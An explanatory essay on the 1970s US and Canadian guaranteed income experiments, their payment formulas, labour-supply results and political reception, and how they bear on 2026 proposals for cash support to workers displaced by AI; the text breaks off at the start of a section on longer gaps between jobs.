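# What the 1970s guaranteed income experiments teach about cash support after automation

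## The five experiments and how their payments worked

A guaranteed income is a government payment that ensures a family has a minimum income, whether or not anyone in the family works. Between 1968 and 1980, the United States ran four large experiments with such payments, and Canada ran one. Researchers offered some low-income families the payments for a few years, left others with existing aid, and compared how the two groups behaved. These were the first large field experiments in economics to use random assignment, according to *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025).

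The experimenters were worried about families that stayed poor even though someone in them had a job, and that concern shaped whom they enrolled and what they measured. People now apply the findings to a different problem, citing them for and against paying cash to workers who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence.

### Why two governments ran experiments

All five experiments tested a negative income tax, a payment that is largest for a family with no income and shrinks as the family earns more. Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, proposed one in his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*. Moffitt (2003) recounts in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy* that Friedman wanted it to replace a "rag bag" of separate welfare programmes. It would help people only because their incomes were low, not because they were old or farmed, and it would let recipients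 who found work keep part of their wages. James Tobin, an economist well to Friedman's left, also took up the idea.

President Lyndon Johnson called for a war on poverty in 1964, and Congress set up the Office of Economic Opportunity that year to lead it. In October 1965 the office proposed a national negative income tax costing $4.7 billion, but Johnson never sent the proposal to Congress. *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, attributes this to the growing cost of the Vietnam War and to opponents' fear that a guaranteed income would lead huge numbers of people to leave work.

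Nobody knew whether that fear was justified. Existing welfare programmes excluded most able-bodied men, so their records gave no evidence of how such men would respond to a guaranteed income. Economists expected people to work less but disagreed about how much less. The cost of a national programme depended on the answer, because a family's payment would rise as its earnings fell.

*Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income* (Hum and Simpson, 1993) credits the idea of an experiment to Heather Ross, a graduate student working for the White House economic advisers in the summer of 1965. Planning began in 1966, and the first New Jersey families received payments in 1968. Officials avoided the words "negative income tax" and called the project a work-incentive experiment, which sounded more hopeful. GAO found that the anti-poverty office was convinced Congress would pass its plan once data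 showed that people kept working.

In a 1970 white paper, Canada's federal government pointed to the trials in New Jersey and Seattle and warned that fears about productivity would hold back any guaranteed income until the trials showed how payments affected work. In June 1974 the federal government and the province of Manitoba agreed to run their own experiment, which became known as Mincome. Manitoba's premier, Edward Schreyer, had pictured a modest demonstration with perhaps 300 to 500 families. Hum and Simpson write that it became an extremely complicated project, modelled on the American experiments and focused mainly on how payments affected work.

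### The payment formula

Two numbers define a negative income tax. The guarantee is the amount a family receives when it has no other income. The take-back rate is the share of each extra dollar earned by which the payment falls. Together they give

payment = guarantee − (take-back rate × earnings)

and the payment stops when this reaches zero. (The experiments counted other income as well as wages, but wages are what matter here.)

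Suppose the guarantee is $16,000 and the take-back rate is 50%. A family that earns nothing receives $16,000. If it earns $20,000, the payment drops by $10,000 to $6,000, and the family has $26,000 in total. Payments end when earnings reach $32,000, the guarantee divided by the take-back rate, which economists call the break-even income. Friedman's own illustration also used a 50% rate, with a guarantee of $3,600 for a family of four in 1978 dollars and payments that ended at $7,200.

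The formula makes it hard to combine a generous guarantee, a low cost and a strong incentive to work. If the take-back rate in the example falls from 50% to 25%, a family keeps three quarters of each dollar it earns, but the break-even income doubles to $64,000 and many more families qualify. Friedman dealt with this by proposing a low guarantee, which he conceded would leave some existing recipients worse off.

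With the right taxes, a universal basic income, meaning an equal payment to everyone whatever they earn, can leave every family with the same money as a negative income tax. For instance, each family could get $16,000 and pay a 50% tax on all its earnings. The table compares this with the negative income tax from the example, which the government finances with a 50% tax on earnings above $32,000.

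| Family earns | Negative income tax | Universal basic income | Family ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | receives $16,000 | receives $16,000, pays $0 | $16,000 |
| $20,000 | receives $6,000 | receives $16,000, pays $10,000 | $26,000 |
| $32,000 | receives and pays nothing | receives $16,000, pays $16,000 | $32,000 |
| $50,000 | pays $9,000 | receives $16,000, pays $25,000 | $41,000 |

The basic income moves much more money through the treasury than the negative income tax, because the government sends cheques to families and then taxes the same money back. Under either scheme, a family keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar it earns. Evidence from a negative income tax is therefore relevant to a basic income, provided the comparison includes the taxes that pay for the basic income.

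Unlike the 1970s experiments, recent flat-payment pilots pay a fixed sum and do not change anyone's taxes, so recipients who earn more lose none of the payment. *Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) excludes the 1970s experiments from its review partly because of this difference.

### Why people might work less, or more

Economists split the expected response into two parts. The income effect comes from having more money. A family that can pay its bills with fewer hours of work may choose to work fewer hours. The substitution effect comes from a change in how much each hour of work adds to the family's income. When an hour adds less than it used to, people give up less money by staying home, so they tend to spend more time there.

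Both parts can be read off the example. Take a parent who works 2,000 hours a year at $10 an hour and so earns $20,000. Under the plan each hour adds only $5, because the payment shrinks by the other $5, and the substitution effect works on that loss. Meanwhile the family would be $6,000 richer if the parent changed nothing, and the income effect works on that gain. In the notation of Hum and Simpson, slightly simplified,

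change in hours = *S* × (change in pay kept per hour) + *I* × (change in income at the old hours)

where *S* is positive and *I* is negative. Pay kept per hour falls by $5 and income at the old hours rises by $6,000, so both terms come out negative. For the working poor, then, theory gives a clear direction. It gives no size, and that is what the experiments were for.

The plan in the example affects a mother already on welfare differently. If her current programme pays $12,000 a year and takes back every dollar she earns, a job at $10 an hour adds nothing to her income until she has earned more than $12,000, so she has little reason to take one. Under the plan, each hour of work would add $5, and the substitution effect would favour work. The higher guarantee would discourage it, but she already works no hours, so her hours can only stay at zero or rise.

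The strength of this pull depended on the welfare programme a family would be leaving. The main American programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, mostly served single mothers. After letting recipients keep a small monthly amount, it took back 100% of earnings until 1967 and 67% from then until 1981. Manitoba's programme took back close to 100% throughout its experiment, according to Riddell and Riddell's *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2021). A Manitoba mother who switched to a 50% plan therefore went from keeping almost nothing of an extra dollar to keeping half of it. An American mother who made the same switch went from keeping 33 cents to keeping 50, but on a 70% plan she kept only 30. Deductions for work expenses often brought the real welfare rate below 67%, which narrowed the gain further. It is not surprising that the economists running the American experiments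 had no firm expectation about whether single mothers would work more or less, as Moffitt reported in *The negative income tax* (1981).

A negative income tax can also lead families just above the break-even income to work less. In the example, a family earning $34,000 gets nothing. If it cut its earnings to $30,000, it would receive $1,000, so its total income would fall by only $3,000. Some families would accept that for the extra time. Whether a negative income tax raises or lowers the amount of work across a whole population depends on how many people are in each group: on welfare, in low-paid work, or just above the break-even income.

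### What each experiment offered

The table shows the number of families enrolled. Other sources count husbands, wives and single mothers separately, or only the families that researchers kept in their final analysis, so the same experiment can appear with very different sample sizes. New Jersey enrolled 1,357 families, but its original findings on work are based on 693 of them. Most of the American figures come from GAO, and the income ceilings from Burtless, in *The Work Response*. The Manitoba figures come from Hum and Simpson and from Tomchuk (2022), in *Manitoba’s Mincome experiment*.

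| Experiment | Dates | Families | Family types | Income ceiling (% of poverty line) | Guarantees (% of poverty line) | Take-back rates | Payments lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey-Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | Two-parent | 150 | 50, 75, 100, 125 | 30%, 50%, 70% | 3 years |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | 73% two-parent, 13% headed by a woman, 14% headed by someone aged 59 or over | 150 | 50, 75, 100 | 30%, 50%, 70% | 3 years |
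| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,799 | 41% two-parent, 59% single-parent | 240 at first, later some families above it | 77, 101 | 40%, 60% | 3 years |
| Seattle-Denver | 1971–78, a few families to 1980 | 4,800 | 61% two-parent, 39% single-parent | 325 | 90, 116, 135 | 50%, 70%, or a rate starting at 70% or 80% and falling as income rose | 3 years (71%), 5 years (25%), 20 years planned (4%) |
| Manitoba (Mincome) | 1974–78 | 1,187 in Winnipeg, plus the town of Dauphin | Two-parent, single-parent and single adults | About 150 | C$3,800, C$4,800, C$5,800 a year for a family of four | 35%, 50%, 75% | 3 years |

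Dates vary by a year or two between sources, depending on whether the author counts from enrolment, from the first payment or from the first interview. Sources disagree outright on the Seattle-Denver ceiling. Hum and Simpson put it at about 150% of the poverty line, like New Jersey's. Burtless gives 325%, which fits better with GAO's description of the limits in Gary and Seattle-Denver as looser than those in the two earlier experiments.

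The New Jersey and rural experiments admitted only families with incomes below 150% of the poverty line. This excluded nearly everyone who might have cut back on work to qualify, especially two-earner couples, so the experiments could not measure that response.

Local conditions and politics both affected the choice of sites. New Jersey had many poor city families, officials who welcomed the project and, when the experiment was being planned, no federal welfare plan for unemployed fathers. The rural sites were in a part of North Carolina where poverty was widespread and in Iowa, where poor families lived amid general prosperity. In Gary, researchers could study Black families headed by women, and every family in the sample was Black. Seattle and Denver extended the experiments to the West, and Denver also added Mexican-American families. None of the sites was a city as large as New York,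 Chicago or Los Angeles.

Seattle-Denver was by far the most expensive of the four American experiments, costing an estimated $76 million of the roughly $110 million total. It was also more generous on average, and some of its plans kept paying families until they earned three times the poverty line. The formula predicts a larger response there than in New Jersey, so such a difference would not mean that one of the two experiments was wrong. Seattle-Denver also offered job counselling and education subsidies, and Gary offered day-care subsidies and referrals to social services.

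None of the American experiments required people to work or look for a job, and payments in Manitoba did not depend on having a job either. Families reported their income every month, and the formula determined their payment.

Dauphin, a Manitoba town of about 10,000 people, was the only site where every low-income family could claim. All of them were on the same plan, with a guarantee of C$4,800 and a 50% take-back rate. A family of four with C$2,000 in wages lost C$1,000 of the payment and had C$5,800 in all. Researchers call such a place a saturation site. The programme there also affects neighbours, employers and schools, whereas a few hundred families scattered across a city are too few to change the city around them. But no one in Dauphin could serve as a randomly chosen comparison, so researchers have to compare the town with others.

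### Random assignment and the offer effect

The experiments chose at random which families got the offer, except in Dauphin. If families had volunteered, those who already wanted to work less might have signed up first, and researchers could not have separated the effect of the payments from that existing preference. With enough families and a properly run draw, those who get the offer and those who don't start out alike on average in age, health, ambition and every other trait, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the offer.

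The families without the offer form the control group. In the American experiments they made up between 40% and 54% of those enrolled. The draw took place within bands of similar income, under a rule that steered the poorest families away from the most generous plans to save money, and so a fair comparison has to set families against controls in the same band. Burtless writes the standard calculation as an equation:

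hours = *α* + *β* × offer + *γ* × band + *δ* × traits + error

"Offer" is 1 for a family with a place on any plan and 0 for a control family, "band" stands for the income and other groupings used in the draw, and "traits" covers things like age and schooling. The main quantity, *β*, is the average difference in hours between otherwise similar people with and without the offer.

Control families could still claim ordinary welfare. Families offered the experimental payment had to choose between it and welfare, but they could go back to welfare at any time, and organisers made sure that single mothers who left welfare kept benefits such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor. Every result therefore compares a guaranteed income with the welfare system of its time and place. That system gave single mothers substantial support but often offered couples little. In January 1969, a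 few months after the first New Jersey families enrolled, the state began paying welfare to families with unemployed fathers, at rates among the highest in the country. The New Jersey experiment was meant to compare a guaranteed income with almost no support, but for most of its families it ended up comparing a guaranteed income with fairly generous welfare.

*β* measures the offer effect, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. It averages over everyone who got the offer, including families who earned too much to receive a cheque and families who turned it down. Suppose 100 people get the offer, 40 of them earn above the break-even income and change nothing, and the other 60 each work two hours a week less. The offer effect is then a reduction of 1.2 hours a week, although the people who responded cut their work by two.

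Looking only at families that received money would give a larger but less accurate estimate of the effect. A family receives money when its earnings are low, and earnings are low partly because its members work less. Selecting recipients therefore means selecting people by the behaviour under study, which removes the balance that the lottery created.

The offer effect is an average, so different changes in people's hours can produce the same figure. If 40 people who each work 40 hours a week get the offer and their average falls by one hour, each may be working one hour less, or one may have stopped working while the others kept the same hours.

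## How the results were read, in Congress then and in the AI debate now

While the experiments were running, two American presidents asked Congress for something close to a guaranteed income. Politicians on both sides cited the findings, often before the researchers had finished analyzing them, and drew opposite conclusions from the same figures. Much the same is happening now in the debate over cash for workers displaced by AI.

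### Nixon's plan and the first New Jersey figures

President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, a small negative income tax for families with children, in August 1969. A family of four with no other income would get $1,600 a year. Families could earn $720 before the payment began to shrink, and would then lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar. Parents who could work would have to accept a job or training, except mothers of young children. Leaving food stamps aside, the guarantee came to a little over 40% of the poverty line, lower than under any plan in the New Jersey experiment.

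New Jersey was the only experiment far enough along to be useful, and it was barely half over. In *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, Levine, Watts and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the experiments, describe how the administration pressed the researchers to release findings long before they were ready. The preliminary figures showed very moderate reductions in work, which suited the White House. Opponents in Congress called the figures premature, with some justification.

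The House passed the plan in April 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee blocked it. A second version passed the House in 1971 and failed in the Senate the next year. Conservatives objected that the plan would put millions more people on welfare, and many liberals and welfare-rights groups thought $1,600 was far too little to live on, but neither objection depended much on how many hours fathers in New Jersey were working.

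Robert Levine ran research and planning at the federal anti-poverty office. He recalls that when the economists first suggested a trial, the office's head of congressional relations warned it would be "an experiment on how to kill a program on the Hill."

### Carter's plan and the end of Mincome

President Jimmy Carter tried again in 1977 with the Program for Better Jobs and Income, which combined cash for poor families with up to 1.4 million public jobs. His welfare secretary, Joseph Califano, presented it to the Senate partly as a way to keep families together. In many states only single-parent families could get cash, so a father who could not feed his children might help them most by leaving. The program would remove that incentive by paying couples too.

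The first Seattle-Denver results on marriage came out the same year and pointed the other way. Over two years, nearly twice as many couples split up among those offered the payments as in the control group. *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) describes how senators used this finding. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had championed Nixon's plan and now chaired the hearings on Carter's, told Califano that the experiment "casts for the first time some real doubt" on the promise of family stability. Russell Long, chairman of the full Finance Committee, also challenged Califano with the results and had them put in the record. In November 1978 Moynihan's subcommittee held three days of hearings on the research, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978).

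Carter's plan never reached a floor vote in either house. Robinson Hollister, another economist in the retrospective by Levine and colleagues, believes the marriage findings did much to defeat it, and recalls that Moynihan recanted his support for a guaranteed income. Gilbert Steiner, a scholar of family policy who reviewed the testimony four years later, thought the findings had persuaded key politicians that any guaranteed income the country could afford would harm family stability.

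The senators were drawing large conclusions from limited evidence. The researchers had designed Seattle-Denver to measure work, and its director, Robert Spiegelman, wrote that they studied marriage seriously only after the unexpected result appeared. Seattle-Denver's guarantees started at 90% of the poverty line, while Carter's basic benefit was about 65%, and none of the Seattle-Denver plans included a public job. A decade later, Cain and Wissoker reanalyzed the data and disputed that the payments had broken up marriages.

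Canada's experiment ended more quietly. Inflation and unemployment had pushed up the cost of Mincome's payments, and the federal and provincial governments, which had both lost interest, closed the project without a final report. Staff boxed up most of the records unanalysed. Derek Hum, who had been Mincome's research director, and Wayne Simpson later worked out how the Winnipeg families had changed their working hours. Dauphin got little attention until the 2000s, when Evelyn Forget, a health economist at the University of Manitoba, began looking for effects of the payments in the province's medical records. Mincome therefore had no influence on the political fights of the 1970s, and many people first heard of it decades later as a story about better health.

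### What the newspapers got wrong

The experimenters expected people to work somewhat less and were pleased that the reduction was so small. Karl Widerquist writes in the introduction to the retrospective that many newspapers treated any reduction as a crushing blow to the whole idea. That reaction overshadowed the finding that mattered more for policy, that the reduction was too small to make a programme unaffordable.

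This reading was wrong to treat the direction of the effect as the discovery. Harold Watts, who helped run the New Jersey experiment, says that nobody doubted the direction and that the question was how large the effect would be.

The Heritage Foundation's *Universal Basic Income Has Been Tried Before. It Didn't Work* (2018) repeats the mistake. It follows the political scientist Charles Murray in saying that the planners hoped a minimum income would encourage work and then saw their worst fears come true. Some increase in work was at least possible in theory for single mothers on welfare, but Watts's account rules it out for the two-parent working families of New Jersey, where the experiments began.

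Reports about marriage had a different problem, which was that they used the most dramatic figure. Martin Anderson, a prominent critic of welfare, quoted a 430% rise in break-ups among white couples on one of the guarantees, but that figure covered only the first six months. The experiment's final report, in 1983, gave 40 to 60%.

### How one result could look small or large

Hollister reports that families cut their combined working time by about 13%, from a starting point of 35 hours a week. This was a drop of about four and a half hours, with the main, second and third earners each working about an hour and a half less. He estimates that this response would add about 25% to the cost of a national programme with a guarantee near the poverty line, compared with the cost if everyone kept working as before. He says that result could be viewed favourably or unfavourably.

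Both descriptions can be accurate. The parent in the earlier example works 2,000 hours a year, earns $20,000 and receives a payment of $6,000. If the parent works 13% less, earnings fall to $17,400 and the payment rises to $7,300. The table lists five correct descriptions of this change.

| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Hours of work | 5 fewer a week |
| Earnings | 13% lower |
| Cost to the government, compared with no change in work | 22% higher |
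| Share of the payment that only replaces lost earnings | 36% |
| Family income, compared with having no plan | 23.5% higher |

A supporter would quote the five hours and the higher family income, while an opponent would point out that more than a third of the money only replaced lost wages. The Heritage Foundation prefers the opponent's kind of measure, and its figure is much higher than the one in the example. It reports that earnings fell by $660 for every $1,000 of extra benefits, so the government had to spend about $3,000 to make a family $1,000 better off.

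Nobody had said before the experiments how large a fall in work would be too large, so there was no agreed way to decide which description should settle the matter. Levine remembers the aim as finding out whether a guaranteed income would kill the incentive to work, with no commitment to proving that it wouldn't. That was honest science, but it didn't specify how large a fall would count as killing the incentive. Watts remembers a worry about producing "a generation of layabouts", and if that was the test, the payments passed it comfortably. He also mentions a harder test, which is whether the payments left families less poor. A family that worked less until its lost earnings equalled the payment would consider itself better off but be no less poor, and a programme with that result would fail as a remedy for poverty.

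The planners could have turned the harder test into a rule. In 1968, for instance, they could have announced that a plan would succeed if each dollar paid out raised family income by at least 50 cents. The family in the table would pass, at 64 cents, and the Heritage Foundation's figure of 34 cents would fail. Such a rule would have been difficult to write because people wanted different things from the programme. Someone who cared most about poverty could accept a large drop in work if incomes still rose. Taxpayers would look at the cost, and people who believe healthy adults should support themselves would see even a small drop in work as a loss in itself. But they would at least have argued about these aims openly before there were any results, instead of afterwards and indirectly, by disputing whether 13% was a big number.

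### What people concluded

Hum and Simpson reviewed all five experiments and judged that they showed few bad effects and a smaller cut in work than people would have guessed without them. Those who share this view judge the cut against the mass flight from work that opponents had predicted in the 1960s. Watts could not remember anyone who took the grant, left the labour market and "sat on the porch and whittled for three years." He saw people take longer to look for work, or go from 65 hours a week to 60.

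Watts thinks the experiment, if anything, exaggerated the drop in work. Nobody pressed the families to find jobs, and because the payments lasted only three years, time off cost them less in lost earnings during those years than it would afterward. He compares this to a sale on laundry soap, when people stock up while the price is low. A permanent payment would give them no reason to hurry. Hollister adds that later research found much the same pattern among American couples who received the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage top-up for low-paid workers, with second earners using some of the money to spend more time at home. Forget found that Dauphin residents went to hospital less often while the payments lasted, a change that the work figures don't measure.

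Opponents point out that the experiments were randomised trials, the best evidence anyone had, and that people offered money without conditions worked less. The Heritage Foundation cites reductions in work of 9% for husbands, 20% for wives and 25% for single mothers. It also cites a result more relevant to displaced workers. Husbands who lost a job during the experiment stayed unemployed more than two months longer than similar men without the offer, and wives almost a year longer. If the purpose of aid is to get people back to supporting themselves, the offer worked against that purpose by prolonging unemployment.

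Murray also makes a good argument that the experiments measured only the extra discouragement from a guaranteed income, because the welfare open to control families already discouraged work. The fall in work would have looked larger against a control group with no aid. Others on this side cared as much about family and character as about hours worked. The writer George Gilder told Congress in 1980 that "millions of jobs and marriages would be in jeopardy" if couples came into what he called a welfare culture.

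These critics disagree on what to do instead. Murray supports a universal basic income, provided it replaces all other transfers and the offices that run them. The Heritage Foundation rejects that and would expand the Earned Income Tax Credit, because the credit pays only people who work. The foundation also cites a 2016 survey in which 70% of Americans said they would enjoy having a paid job even if they didn't need the money. It takes this as a sign of how much work matters to people, but the result could equally be a reason to expect most of them to keep working if they received a basic income.

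All the figures in this dispute, including the encouraging ones, come from the original analyses, several of which Riddell and Riddell have since overturned.

Widerquist, a leading advocate of basic income, thinks both camps are wrong to treat the experiments as a forecast of what a national programme would do to working hours. Outside Dauphin, the experiments were too small for employers to notice. Under a national programme, millions of people might cut their hours at once. Employers short of staff would then have to raise pay, which would lead some of those people to work more again. The experiments measured the initial cut in hours but not the effect of higher pay. Advocates of basic income who accept this argument can no longer cite a small fall in work as proof that the policy would be safe. The data are still useful, because any estimate of what happens once wages change has to start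 from how people respond at today's wages.

### The same arguments after AI

In the 1970s Congress wanted to know whether payments would cause people to stop working, whereas the AI debate is about what to pay people who have lost their jobs to machines. The heads of three large AI companies have discussed some form of public payment, but their ideas differ more than the shared label "basic income" suggests.

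The most cautious is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls first for better statistics on job losses and for incentives that keep people employed, such as tax breaks for firms that avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job. It proposes long-term income support only if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. That support could take the form of a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Amodei considers people's need for purpose "ultimately more important" than the money, and thinks policy can do little about it beyond buying time.

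His company's policy framework ties the responses to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, Anthropic (2026) recommends investment accounts for all Americans, training grants and similar measures. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. It lists basic income only for unemployment above any historical peak, alongside options such as sovereign wealth funds and shares in AI companies for workers, and writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. The framework draws on studies of unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining, but does not cite the guaranteed income experiments. Anthropic does make a point close to the old dispute, writing that longer unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work.

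Sam Altman of OpenAI was once the AI industry's best-known supporter of basic income but has since become less supportive. In May 2026, he said a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need." Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as favoring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else." Owning compute would mean having a claim on the computing power that runs AI. A month earlier, OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund in the policy paper introduced by its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

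Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, has made the most generous proposal with the least explanation. In a post of April 2026, reprinted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he calls federal cheques that provide a "universal HIGH INCOME" the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He expects no inflation, because AI and robots will increase the supply of goods much faster than the money supply grows. He doesn't specify in the post how large the cheques would be or what tax would fund them. Musk does see a danger in the idea, but not the one that worried Congress. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he warned that if people get everything they want, "it means that your job won't matter."

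The 1970s results apply only partly to these ideas. Musk's cheque and the returns on Altman's fund would not shrink as a person earned more, so they have no take-back rate, although the taxes that pay for them could have a similar effect. They would still have an income effect, the tendency of people with more money to work less, and a high income would make it stronger. The most generous plan in any of the experiments guaranteed 135% of the poverty line. Nobody has tested what people do when the guarantee is several times that, so applying the old estimates to it would be guesswork.

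Goldman (2026) reports that some critics saw OpenAI's paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism", a way to talk about the future while avoiding rules now. Weeks worries that a safety net designed by companies would leave citizens dependent on them, and argues that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. Politicians have also begun to take up the theme. According to Fortune (2026), President Donald Trump said in June 2026 that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public.

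Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Semafor that mass unemployment from AI remained speculative, with the US unemployment rate at 4.3%, and that people would move into other jobs as machines took over some tasks. He estimated that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget. He also made the Heritage Foundation's argument with newer data, citing recent basic income trials in which recipients worked less and showed little sign of starting more businesses or of lasting gains in mental health.

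Widerquist criticises Musk from the opposite direction in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. He calls the high income a rebranding of an old idea and the promise of no inflation wishful thinking, since at some point the government would have to tax the wealthy to hold down their spending. He also thinks Musk has misidentified the problem. In his account, half a century of automation has left unemployment no higher than in the 1960s, and the harm has been low pay and insecure work. He therefore considers a basic income already overdue, whatever AI does next. He estimates that one just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of national income. Bourne's estimate, in the trillions, counts every cheque in full, while a figure as low as Widerquist's must leave out the money that people would pay straight back in tax.

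Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, has proposed an "AI Dividend" meant to answer the criticism that cash support for automation is premature. He told Semafor that payments would start automatically once certain economic triggers were met, with money from a tax on AI use and from government stakes in the leading AI companies. Bores calls it an insurance policy, which would pay nothing if the job losses never came.

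Both Bores and Anthropic thus want to settle in advance when help should begin, which the planners of the 1960s did not do. But those planners also failed to say what result would count as failure, and a trigger for starting payments does not settle that. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $200 million for a fund that will pay for large research trials, and the company says it will revise its proposals as evidence comes in. Unless the people running those trials state beforehand how much less work they would accept, and in return for what, their results are likely to be read as both success and failure, as the earlier ones were.

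### Where the readings part

Some of this disagreement is about values, and data will not settle it. Someone who thinks adults owe it to others to work will never weigh a lost hour of work as Watts does. Other parts depend on facts that research could, in principle, establish.

One unsettled question is how much less people worked. Supporters and opponents have mostly accepted the original estimates and argued over what they mean, though errors in the data could have made those estimates too high or too low. Another is why people worked less. The Heritage Foundation attributes the reduction to the unconditional money, not to the rate at which payments shrank as earnings rose. If that is right, flat cheques and dividends would reduce work too. If the shrinking payments caused most of the reduction, a flat payment would avoid part of it, depending on the taxes used to fund it.

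What people did with the time also matters. A man who was unemployed for two extra months might have held out for a better job or stopped looking, and the number is the same in both cases. A national programme might also affect work differently from a trial. Watts expects a permanent programme to reduce work by less than a three-year one, and Widerquist expects rising wages to pull some people back into work, but neither effect could show up in a short experiment on scattered families.

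What the results mean for displaced workers depends largely on whether other jobs are available. The families of the 1970s mostly had work or could hope to find it, and the experiments measured how much less they worked when offered money. If AI leaves plenty of other jobs, as Bourne expects, that is still the right thing to measure, and the Heritage Foundation's preference for a tax credit tied to work makes sense. If AI leaves too few jobs, a guaranteed income would do little to reduce employment, and the tax credit pays nothing to people who cannot find work.

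## How much recipients cut their work in the original studies

Two economists each averaged the results of the four American experiments. Robins (1985), in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings*, found that husbands offered the payments worked 89 fewer hours a year (5%) than husbands in the control group. Wives worked 117 fewer hours (21%) and single mothers 123 fewer (13%). Burtless (1986) estimated reductions of 119 hours (7%) for husbands, 93 (17%) for wives and 133 (17%) for single mothers. At 40 hours a week, Robins's figures equal a little over two weeks of full-time work a year for husbands and about three weeks for wives and single mothers.

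Results varied a good deal from site to site. The table gives the change in hours worked per year, with the percentage change in brackets. The figures for individual American experiments come from Burtless, and those for Manitoba come from Hum and Simpson.

| | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey-Pennsylvania | −21 (−1%) | −56 (−25%) | none enrolled |
| Rural | −56 (−3%) | −178 (−28%) | too few to analyse |
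| Gary | −114 (−7%) | +14 (+5%) | −112 (−30%) |
| Seattle-Denver | −164 (−9%) | −128 (−18%) | −144 (−14%) |
| US average, Burtless | −119 (−7%) | −93 (−17%) | −133 (−17%) |
| US average, Robins | −89 (−5%) | −117 (−21%) | −123 (−13%) |
| Manitoba (Winnipeg) | −17 (−1%), including single men | −15 (−3%) | −79 (−7%) |

### How firm the averages were

Burtless weighted each experiment by the number of people in its analysis, which gave Seattle-Denver 56% of the weight for couples and 66% for single mothers. Husbands' hours also fell most in Seattle-Denver, so it accounts for about 92 of the 119 hours in their average reduction. The American average therefore mostly reflects Seattle-Denver, which paid more than the other experiments.

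Seattle-Denver was also the only experiment whose results were clearly statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. Hum and Simpson judged that the estimates from the other three American experiments generally fell short of that standard. Some of those estimates look odd, such as the one from New Jersey that Black husbands with the offer worked 36 hours a year more than those without it. Greenberg and Shroder (1991), in *Digest of the Social Experiments*, trace this to the control group, whose hours fell sharply for no known reason while the hours of husbands with the offer barely changed.

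The estimates also depended on which samples and statistical models researchers chose. For single mothers in Gary, the estimated fall in work ranges from 10% in Robins's survey to 30% in Burtless's.

Recipients cut their work least in Manitoba. Hum and Simpson followed people in Winnipeg from 1974 to 1977 and measured how each person's hours changed. Men's hours dropped steeply whether or not they were offered the payments. In earlier work, Hum and Simpson had found significant falls among people offered the payments, but these disappeared once they accounted for the general decline. For men and wives, the remaining effect is close to zero. The figure for single mothers is less reliable because it averages an estimate of 44 hours, from all four years, with one of 115 hours, from 1974 and 1976 alone. Neither is statistically significant, but with fewer than 600 yearly observations, a real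 fall of 100 hours could easily have gone undetected.

These estimates were good evidence that a guaranteed income would not cause a mass withdrawal from work. Husbands, whose idleness opponents had feared most, kept more than 90% of their hours in every experiment. The estimates also suggested that the payments reduced work somewhat, since nearly all of them were negative. Later work revises their size and, for single mothers, their direction. Riddell and Riddell conclude that random assignment failed in Gary and Seattle, and that single mothers in Denver and Manitoba worked more in response to the offer.

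### Why the percentages are higher for wives

According to the government's summary, which GAO reproduces, husbands worked 2 fewer hours a week and wives 2.5 fewer. That was a 6% cut from the husbands' average of 33.3 hours and a 20% cut from the wives' average of 12.5.

That average was low because it counted the many wives without jobs as working zero hours. Suppose that 88 of every 100 husbands and 33 of every 100 wives have a job, all at 38 hours a week, which gives averages close to the real ones. If five of the husbands and seven of the wives stop working, husbands' hours fall by 6% and wives' hours fall by 21%, even though only two more wives than husbands stopped.

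New Jersey's sample exaggerated the contrast. Its income ceiling kept out most couples with two earners, so much of the sample consisted of large families in which the wife had no job. The most dramatic figure, a 55% fall in hours worked among Hispanic wives there, amounts to 99 hours a year, or less than two hours a week. Moffitt suspected it was a statistical fluke.

Wives cut their work by a larger percentage than husbands did. They also cut more hours according to Robins's survey, but fewer according to Burtless's.

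### Young people

Young people cut their work the most. Robins estimated that they reduced it by an average of about four weeks of full-time work a year, twice the reduction for husbands. Greenberg and Shroder report that the employment rate of dependents fell by 46% in the rural experiment.

A drop in teenagers' work is less of a concern if they are in school instead, which seems to have happened at some sites. New Jersey teenagers on the moderately generous plans earned less than those in the control group but were 25 to 50% more likely to finish high school. In Gary some teenagers, mostly from the poorer families, were more likely to stay in school and less likely to look for work. But the final report on Seattle-Denver, which had by far the largest sample, found a major drop in young people's working hours and no sign of a rise in school attendance.

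### Longer gaps between jobs

Average hours fell mostly because some people stopped working for a time, while those who stayed in work kept nearly the same hours. The table shows the effect of the offer in the second year of the Seattle-Denver experiment, from Greenberg and Shroder's summary of the 1983 final report.

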